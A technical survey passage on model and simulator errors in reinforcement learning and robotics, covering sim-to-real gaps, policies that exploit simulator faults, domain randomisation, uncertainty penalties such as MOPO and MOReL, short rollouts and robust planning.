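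Learned reward models lie in between, because they predict human judgement and people can check those predictions by judging new answers. *AI Finds A Way* also describes the boundary between flawed rewards and flawed training environments as fuzzy, since the two together define the task.

A correct reward doesn't protect an agent from a wrong model. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller had the right reward, survival, and still learned to exploit the model. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the error in a policy's predicted return by

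ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_dyn / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))),

where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the worst errors in the reward and in the next state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change, and the bound requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1.

A perfect reward removes only the term with ε_rew. If γ is 0.9 and both L_r(1 + L_π) and L_f(1 + L_π) equal 1, that term is 10 times the reward error, and the other is 90 times the error in the next state. The bound held in all 525 of the researchers' test cases, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual error. They also prove that random noise in the rewards averages out over many rollouts, but a systematic bias generally does not.

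Engineers could offset a wrong model through the reward only by subtracting the bonus that the model's errors create, and they would need to know those errors to calculate it. *HaWMPO* uses penalties as a rough substitute, and the best penalty strength varied between groups of tasks, from 0.3 to 1.

Human feedback about the goal can reinforce a model's errors. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) describe two imagined routes through a maze, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three but passes through a wall. A person asked to pick the better solution may well choose the shorter route. The researchers therefore ask people which route is more realistic and use the answers to retrain the world model itself. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 such comparisons, concentrated where the model was most uncertain, raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6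 to 97.2 per cent.

A program that had access to the true maze supplied the answers in these tests, so the results don't show how well people would do. Each comparison also carries little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match the result of training on 1,000 recorded moves.

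## From simulation to the real world

People write some world models by hand, such as the physics simulators in which robot engineers often train and test policies. These simulators compute each next state from equations of motion, and they are lossy too. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that physics engines only approximate physical laws, because exact simulation would take too much computation. The approximations contribute to the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy made in simulation runs on a real robot.

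People who build a simulator can usually list what they left out. They may use one friction value for a whole table, treat hard objects as perfectly rigid, or leave out delays and sensor noise. Some omissions cause errors whose direction and size can be predicted. If a simulator omits a 40-millisecond delay, a real arm moving at half a metre per second will overshoot by 2 centimetres. Errors involving contact are harder to predict. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) notes that touch depends on the fine texture of surfaces, which no standard robot description file records. Two surfaces with the same description may therefore grip differently.

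### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested what happens when a simulator has the wrong amount of noise. They simulated the Khepera, a small robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors, and fitted the simulation to measurements of its sensors and motors. They then evolved small neural networks to steer the simulated robot, repeatedly copying the best networks with random changes. They ran the evolution five times for each task and noise level, and tried the resulting networks on the real robot. The table shows how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 10.

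| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers gave these scores by eye, but the networks that evolved with measured noise scored best on both tasks. The direction of the mismatch between simulation and reality was also fairly regular. Seven of the ten networks that evolved without noise behaved more noisily on the real robot than in simulation, and nine of the ten that evolved with double noise were less noisy or less responsive.

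One network from the noiseless simulation circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it drifted off this route and hit obstacles on the side where the network was blind. Another network relied on the doubled noise in its simulation. It drove forwards only when the sensors on both sides registered enough light, but when the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too low. The doubled noise occasionally pushed both over the threshold, which was enough to move the robot forwards. The real robot had only ordinary noise, so it jittered from side to side and hardly advanced. Adding noise therefore doesn't make a simulator safe by itself, because a policy can come to depend on the noise.

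A policy can also depend on a fault in the simulator's arithmetic. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulator. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each short time step. The resulting errors were small for ordinary movement but could build up in fast movement. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by twitching small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

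A weight on a spring shows how regular such errors can be. If it swings with angular frequency ω, the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² in every step of length Δt. The energy always grows, and does so faster for quicker movements. Anyone who knew this formula could have predicted that the simulation would add energy, but not that a creature would swim by twitching. Lehman and colleagues warn that people overestimate in hindsight how predictable such exploits were.

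### Sliding along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how much one such fault distorts test results. They scanned a room in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Nine trained agents then each made 45 attempts in the simulator and 45 on a real wheeled robot to reach given points among cardboard obstacles.

An agent that hit a wall in the Habitat simulator slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped. For each run, the main score, SPL, is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, or zero if the agent fails. Habitat measured a slide as a straight line, even if that line passed through a wall, so an agent's path could appear shorter than the shortest possible path. The researchers compared Habitat with and without sliding.

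| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Average SPL in simulation (0.57 on the robot) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Agents with a higher SPL in simulation | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Correlation with the robot, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Correlation with the robot, success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated attempt, so their success rates were almost useless for predicting which would fail on the robot. The two higher correlations are probably slightly inflated by the optimiser's curse, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise on the same nine agents and kept the best one. Unlike in the Khepera study, the best combination had no motor noise. Kadian's team suspects that their noise model didn't match real conditions.

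Someone who knew about the sliding could have predicted the direction of the error, because a shortcut that exists only in simulation raises the simulated score. The size was harder to predict. In simulation, eight agents scored between 0.05 and 0.25 too high, and the ninth scored 0.16 too low.

Only part of the error came from agents that had learned to exploit the fault. In a larger set of scanned buildings, switching sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three agents that had trained with sliding, but also by 0.17 for the other six. Sliding is the default in many physics simulators, but *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) switched it off so that agents couldn't exploit it.

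### Training in many simulated worlds

Engineers can remove a simulator fault once they find it, but they rarely know the exact friction or mass of every object a robot will encounter. Domain randomisation trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different values for such properties.

1. Choose which physical settings to vary, such as mass, friction and delay, and a range for each.
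2. Draw a value for every setting, which defines one simulated world.
3. Run the policy in that world and record its return.
4. Repeat this in many worlds, adjusting the policy to raise its average return.
5. Run the finished policy on the real robot, usually without further training.

Engineers can also vary colours, lighting and camera positions. He and Xu describe a detector that Tobin and colleagues trained in 2017 using only randomised synthetic images. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI later widened the ranges of variation automatically as its policy improved, and a robot hand trained this way manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

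The average return in the training worlds is still too optimistic. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, explain why. Let J(θ, ξ) be the return of policy θ in a world with settings ξ, and J(θ) its average over all possible settings. Training can use only n worlds, so it maximises

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

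For a policy fixed in advance, this estimate is right on average. For the policy that training selects, it is too high on average, because

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ max E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = max J(θ).

This is the optimiser's curse again, but here the error comes from the random choice of simulated worlds. Suppose half of all tables are rough and half are smooth. A firm push earns 1 point on a rough table and nothing on a smooth one, a gentle push does the reverse, and a medium push earns 0.6 on both. With one simulated table, training selects the push that works best on that table. Its estimated score is 1 point, but it averages only 0.5 across all tables. With two simulated tables, the estimated score averages 0.8 and the real score averages 0.55. With a hundred, training nearly always selects the medium push, and the estimated score is close to the real 0.6.

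Muratore and colleagues use the term "simulation optimisation bias" for the return that the selected policy θc loses compared with the best policy:

G(θc) = max J(θ) − J(θc).

To estimate it, they draw new worlds and train a copy of the selected policy further on them to get a reference policy. They then run both policies in the new worlds, from the same starting states and with the same noise. The estimate is the reference policy's average lead over the selected policy. It tends to be too high, because the reference policy trained on the same worlds used for the comparison, but an overestimate is the safer error. Their procedure repeats this with several reference policies and stops training once an upper confidence limit on the lead is small enough. Otherwise it starts again with more worlds.

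A small estimate doesn't guarantee success on a real robot. The fresh worlds come from the same simulator. If it lets agents slide along walls in all of them, both the selected policy and the reference policy can do so, and the measured lead may be close to zero.

Domain randomisation also lowers performance. The medium push scores 0.6 everywhere, whereas a policy given the table's friction would score 1. Wider ranges usually make the policy more cautious, and He and Xu report that engineers still set them largely by trial and error. A policy with a memory can recover some of the lost performance by inferring the friction from its first movements. One four-legged robot adapted this way within a fraction of a second.

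Randomisation also cannot supply a mechanism that the simulator lacks. When Tan and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in 2018, randomised physics alone was not enough, and they first had to improve the model of its motors. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) warns that engineers who tune the randomisation ranges for the highest simulated return can end up making the task easier. They can avoid this by choosing the settings that lead to the best real returns, or those that make simulated movements match recorded real ones.

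### Whether the gap has a predictable direction

Some policies transfer very well. He and Xu describe drones that learned to race in simulation, with corrections from real flights, and beat human world champions. Walking robots have crossed real terrain without real-world training. Policies for handling cloth are much harder to transfer. In a 2018 study, a policy trained in randomised simulations succeeded in about 90 per cent of real attempts at the easiest task but only 40 per cent at folding a cloth diagonally.

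Recent studies of robot arms report that simulations can either overestimate or underestimate real-world success. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a cheap robot arm and in a simulated copy of its workspace. None of the policies had been trained on real data from that setup. The simulation overestimated the success rates of all five, by 9 to 31 percentage points, though part of the gap may have arisen because the real tests took place in an unfamiliar setting. The policies ranked in the same order in both tests, which would happen by chance 1 time in 120.

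Simulations usually underestimate policies that learned from real robots. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points below real ones in all but one case. The gap was larger in *SimFoundry* (2026), where two policies stacked dishes in every real attempt but in 34 and 64 per cent of simulated ones. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained without simulated data placed glasses on a wooden shelf in 70 per cent of real attempts and in none of the simulated ones.

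A simple explanation would be that policies do best in the kind of world they trained in. A simulator would then overestimate policies that learned in it and underestimate those that learned from real robots. This rule fits the four studies, but it was drawn from their results, so it needs to be tested on new ones. It already fails for Kadian's agents. None of the six that trained without sliding scored higher in the simulator without sliding than on the robot. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real success rates were nearly equal.

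The ranking of policies is often easier to predict than their success rates, but a simulator that agrees well with real results in one setup may not in another. SIMPLER's rankings had earlier matched real ones, but Hickok cites a comparison with 1,115 real attempts in which the simulator's results agreed only weakly with the robot's.

### Real robots after training in learned simulators

Learned world models can serve as the training simulator too. Those built for robots also err in both directions, but policies trained in them now do better on real robots. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), training with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real-world tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. *WorldSample* (2026) added generated experience to practice on a real robot and averaged 82 per cent success over five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for an existing method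 without generated experience.

The quality of a world model strongly affects how well a policy trained in it works in the real world. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) provides the best-controlled evidence. It compares a policy trained in an existing world model with one trained in a version repaired using simulated examples of different actions from the same start. Each policy made 200 real attempts with the same object placements, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The policy trained in the original model succeeded in 46.0 per cent of attempts, and the one trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5 per cent. The largest gain, from 14 to 62 per cent, came in a scene that required two steps in a row.

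*GroundedDream* reports a similar pattern. Training in a world model raised real-world success by 8 points before the researchers corrected the model's physics and by 20 points afterwards. Training in a poor model may even lower real-world success. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a policy for collecting pens succeeded in 72 per cent of real attempts at first, 64 per cent after training in Ctrl-World and 88 per cent after training in a model that followed actions more closely. Each policy had only 25 attempts, so the fall to 64 per cent amounts to two fewer successes and could be due to chance.

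*World-Gymnast* (2026) compared training in a learned video model with training in the simulator SIMPLER. The learned model led to better real-world results on every task except closing a drawer, even though training in SIMPLER included simulated copies of the test setups. But in SIMPLER, the starting policy rarely completed any task other than closing the drawer. Because the reward was all or nothing, the policy had almost nothing to learn from on those other tasks, so the results don't prove that the learned model was more realistic.

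A learned simulator can also reveal particular failures in advance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes how the Gemini Robotics Team searched for unsafe behaviour in its Veo world model and then reproduced what it found on the real robot. The model underestimated how often policies succeed, so an engineer could have used it to find possible failures but could not have trusted its success rates.

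## Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

Engineers often have to use a world model whose errors they can't remove. They can still limit the damage if they know where the model is unreliable, how fast its errors grow over a rollout, or how the planner's choices cause those errors. If they know none of these, they can plan for the worst plausible model.

### Penalising doubtful predictions

Model errors are most dangerous when an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, because no new attempt can expose them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, lower the reward wherever the model is doubtful:

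r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never below the true error and λ is large enough, no policy's penalised return in the model exceeds its return in the world. The policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return then satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π)

for every policy π, where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u over π's rollouts in the model. The agent therefore does almost as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable.

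Suppose that the block-pushing robot can choose among three pushes, and that the model badly overrates the hard one.

| Push | True return | Predicted return | Doubt u | Score, λ = 0.4 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

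With a weak penalty, the robot picks the hard push and loses 0.5 points compared with the best choice, the medium push. With λ = 1, it picks the medium push, even though the guarantee fails for the hard push, which scores 0.50 but is worth only 0.2. With a strong penalty, it picks the gentle push and loses 0.1 points.

Nobody has an error estimate that is guaranteed to be high enough. Yu and colleagues train several networks that each predict a spread of possible next states, use the largest spread as u, and tune λ by hand. They tested their method, MOPO, on 12 sets of recordings of simulated running and hopping figures, using a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert scores 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the unpenalised method it builds on, and did better on 11 of the 12 sets. It can also outperform the recorded behaviour. When a four-legged figure had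 to run at an angle to the direction in its recordings, MOPO scored 2,531 points, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded attempt and 14 for the unpenalised method. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to policies for real robots.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a strict cutoff instead. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward and can never leave. If u in the table were this distance, a threshold of 0.2 would rule out the hard push, and 0.07 would rule out the medium one too. Unlike MOPO's agent, this one can't take a brief risk to reach a better-known region.

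*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off rollouts in the same way but sets the reward in the absorbing state to zero. This deters the agent from entering the doubtful region if ordinary steps earn positive rewards. If every step carries a penalty, the agent could gain by entering that region to end the penalties.

In Kidambi and colleagues' tests, agents trained without the boundary often got worse after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. Those trained with it improved steadily, and their predicted returns never rose far above the real ones.

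However, caution can reduce performance. On recordings of a hopping figure, half of which came from an expert, MOPO scored 23.7, the unpenalised method 56.0 and simple imitation 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to recover the expert performance in its data. MOReL scored 108.7 on the same kind of recordings, so the loss came from how MOPO applied caution, not from caution itself. But MOReL can also rule out good actions, because it treats a prediction as unknown unless it has evidence that the prediction is accurate.

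### Errors that every network shares

Both measures of doubt fail when all the networks make the same confident mistake. The prediction of network i equals the truth plus b + dᵢ, where b is an error all the networks share and dᵢ is network i's own error. The difference between two predictions is dᵢ − dⱼ, so b cancels out. If every network predicts a return of 1.0 for the hard push, their disagreement is zero, and no value of λ stops the robot from choosing that push.

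Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three networks of the DINO-WM type on PushT. A separate small network converted latent states into block positions, so the researchers could measure errors in pixels. They changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each run with an otherwise identical one without the change. "Surprise" in the table is the difference between the model's latest prediction and the image that arrived.

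| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove to the block | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the networks' predictions became less accurate but agreed more closely. An alarm that went off in 5 per cent of unchanged runs went off in only 2 per cent of the slippery-floor runs. The networks could not have predicted the shove, but their disagreement was still below normal two steps later, when their input showed the displaced block. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13 per cent, more than any of the physical changes did.

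The training data explain much of this. They contained a single friction setting, and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so training did little to teach the networks how a block's past motion affects its next position. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all visible motion, the original DINO-WM's error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3 per cent. Adding more networks trained on the same data would probably not help, since they would not use the motion either. The three networks were trained for only about 5 per cent as many steps as the original model, so the alarm rates might differ for networks trained for longer.

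Disagreement was more useful in familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the error was 0.56 one step ahead, but fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of the imagined rollouts that planners depend on. Surprise did respond to the physical changes, but an agent can measure it only after acting. That is too late to rule out a bad plan in advance, though the agent can still use it to decide when to stop or replan.

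### Filtering rollouts and choosing new data

In 2026, Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, used disagreement both to discard imagined rollouts and to direct exploration. They added five small networks to the third version of Dreamer and defined the model's knowledge boundary as the region where its predictions are reliable. Their method flags step t of a rollout if

u > μₜ + 2σₜ,

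where μₜ and σₜ are the running mean and standard deviation of disagreement at that step. It discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree, so it collects data there.

In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 metres. The measure of crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but stayed about the same per metre. Filtering and exploration each helped separately in the driving tests. On six control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608, but the researchers had picked tasks on which Dreamer was weak, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

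The threshold is relative to the current model's usual level of disagreement, so the filter removes only rollouts in which the networks disagree unusually strongly for that model. If disagreement follows a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of steps exceed the threshold whether the model is good or bad. The filter misses errors that grow at the usual rate in every rollout and errors that all five networks share.

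Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, attribute such failures to gaps in the data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on recordings from 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is converted into an image and back. The second measures how much the prediction is still changing in the last stages of its computation, and the third measures how much predictions differ when they are made from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, all three tended to rise with the rollout error. But the sequences came from the training tasks, so this doesn't show that the signals would detect a change in physics.

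All three signals also rise when there is more motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion. That correction would have made disagreement a worse signal on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where disagreement fell while the block moved almost twice as far as usual. Dividing by the larger motion would have lowered it further.

The signals may be safer to use for choosing which data to collect. Hansen and Wang's system simulates several possible attempts, carries out the one with the highest predicted error and adds the result to the training data. With as few as 50 real attempts, the model adapted to environments it had never seen, and the method performed nearly as well as training on data collected by people. A false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary recording. An error that triggers no signal still goes unrecorded unless the agent comes across it by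 chance.

*MEND* (2026) uses a confidence signal to adjust the predictions themselves. The signal then becomes a target for optimisation, so the adjustment could raise confidence without making a prediction more accurate.

### Planning less far ahead

Errors in a rollout compound, so engineers can also reduce them by keeping rollouts short. The difficulty is that many tasks take hundreds of steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a method called MBPO that separates the length of the rollout from the length of the task:

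1. Act in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Train the world model on all the recordings.
3. Pick recorded states at random and run the current policy for k steps in the model from each one.
4. Improve the policy using these short branches, and repeat.

A second network, called the critic, estimates the rewards that lie beyond the end of a branch.

Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the branched return can exceed the real one. With h = 1/(1 − γ) for the effective horizon, it simplifies to

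2r(γᵏh²ε_π + khε_m),

where r is the largest reward, ε_π is the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error under the current policy. Longer branches reduce the term for the outdated policy but increase the term for model error. Extending a branch from k to k + 1 steps lowers the limit only while γᵏ > ε_m/ε_π. For γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy difference and 11 steps if it is nine tenths of it. If the two are equal, the model brings no benefit.

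The formula explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing k. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy difference of 0.1, the limit for the 69-step branches is about 1,690 points, although no return can exceed 100.

Experiments are a better guide. For a simulated hopping figure, Janner and colleagues got the best results by lengthening the branches from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step branches gave much of the benefit. Branches of 200 steps did worse even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and 500-step branches were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged running task, their method, MBPO, matched in 300,000 real steps what a leading model-free method achieved in 3 million. The model tended to underestimate real returns, so there was little sign that the policy exploited the model's errors.

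Short rollouts don't fully explain MBPO's success, because MBPO also keeps collecting real data. MBPO was the unpenalised method that scored 14 points in Yu and colleagues' angled-running test, which used a fixed set of recordings. It did much better on a jumping task with fixed recordings, scoring 2,971 points against MOPO's 4,017, so it doesn't always fail without new data.

Even the shortest rollout contains any error that the model makes in its first step, such as expecting a block to stop on a wet table. Short rollouts also rely on the critic to estimate distant consequences, and the critic can be wrong too. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that an agent trained only on the shortest possible rollouts, with no estimate of later rewards, ignores the future. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) varies the length of each rollout according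 to the model's estimated uncertainty, so a rollout can continue too long if that estimate misses an error.

### Training on the states that planning produces

A planner may lead an agent to states that are missing from the original recordings. DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell introduced for world models in 2012, addresses this by running the current policy in the real environment, adding the results to the training data and retraining the model. But the model's rollouts can also contain states that never occur in reality, and collecting more real data can't cover those.

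*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrates the problem with a simple shooting game in which three targets have bullseyes that move from side to side. The model's only input is the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the centre will move next. The model with the lowest one-step error gets a few pixels wrong. Its prediction then becomes its next input, and because that image is unlike any in the training data, the model makes more mistakes. Within a few steps the targets disappear from the rollout, so a planner can't learn where to shoot.

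Talvitie's remedy is to run the same actions in the model and in the real game, and at each step to train the model to predict the next real image from its own flawed one. The trained model still can't predict the bullseyes, but it keeps the targets in place, and the planner scored well where ordinary training had failed. Talvitie also proves that, if the game has no randomness and the rollout's actions don't depend on the state, the model's error on these flawed inputs gives a tighter limit on errors in predicted value than the ordinary one-step error does.

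The method can fail in a random world, where even a perfect model would incur a loss under this training. Suppose someone tosses a coin and leaves it on the table. If the model predicts heads but the coin lands tails, training would then teach the model that a coin showing heads is about to show tails. After many tosses, it would learn that a coin lying still turns over half the time.

Training a model on its own outputs can also make it worse. When Talvitie kept the bullseyes still, so that a perfect model was possible, ordinary training did better. With a single model for every step, performance first improved and then collapsed as the training rollouts grew to 15 steps. If a target is missing from the model's image but present in the real one, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. That changes its next outputs, which become its next training inputs. Talvitie prevented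 this feedback loop by using a separate model for each step of the rollout.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

When engineers know neither where the errors are nor how large they are, they can look for a policy that does well even if the model is wrong in the most harmful way. Domain randomisation optimises the average over many versions of a simulator, whereas robust planning optimises the worst case:

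π* = arg max over π of min over P of J(π, P),

where P ranges over a set of plausible models. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as a game between two players. One chooses actions to raise the return. At every step, the other chooses which of three learned networks predicts the next state, and tries to lower the return. In tests on small tasks such as balancing a pole, Foffano found that the resulting policy was more robust to model errors than one that trusted the learned model.

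Choosing the worst network at every step can create a world that none of the networks predicts. Suppose a robot can cross three tiles, and each of three networks predicts that a different tile is slippery, with a 50 per cent chance of a fall there. Each network then gives the crossing a 50 per cent chance of success. Using the most pessimistic network at each tile makes all three slippery, so the chance drops to 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. A robust planner would therefore prefer a detour that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, although the crossing is better if any one of the networks is right.

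According to the survey *World Models*, one advantage of this approach is that it needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. But the planner guards only against conditions that at least one of the models predicts. If all three networks predict normal friction, planning for the worst of them makes the policy no safer on a slippery floor.

### When the policy changes after the correction

A correction that engineers fit to one policy's behaviour can fail for the next policy. Let e(s, a) be the amount by which the model overrates an action, and let d(s, a) be how often a policy takes it. If engineers subtract the old policy's average error from every prediction, the average error that remains under a new policy is

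Σ (d_new(s, a) − d_old(s, a)) e(s, a).

In the table of three pushes, the model's prediction is 0.8 too high for the hard push and correct for the other two. If the old policy used the hard push 5 per cent of the time, its average error was 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from every prediction removes the bias for that policy, but the hard push still has the highest prediction. The robot therefore switches to it, and the average error rises to 0.76.

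Correcting each action separately would prevent this, but only for actions with enough data. A planner would also favour whichever actions were still overrated after correction. The single constant that improved a model's predicted forces on atoms was tested on an easier problem, because nobody had selected the new arrangements of atoms for their predicted results. In planning, even the round-trip check on Wall became less effective when the search ran longer.

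Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and measured the model's error on each new version. The error grew as the policy moved further from the original, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data. Engineers who start with more data can therefore change a policy more before they need to measure the errors again, though these tests don't show how long a fitted correction would last.
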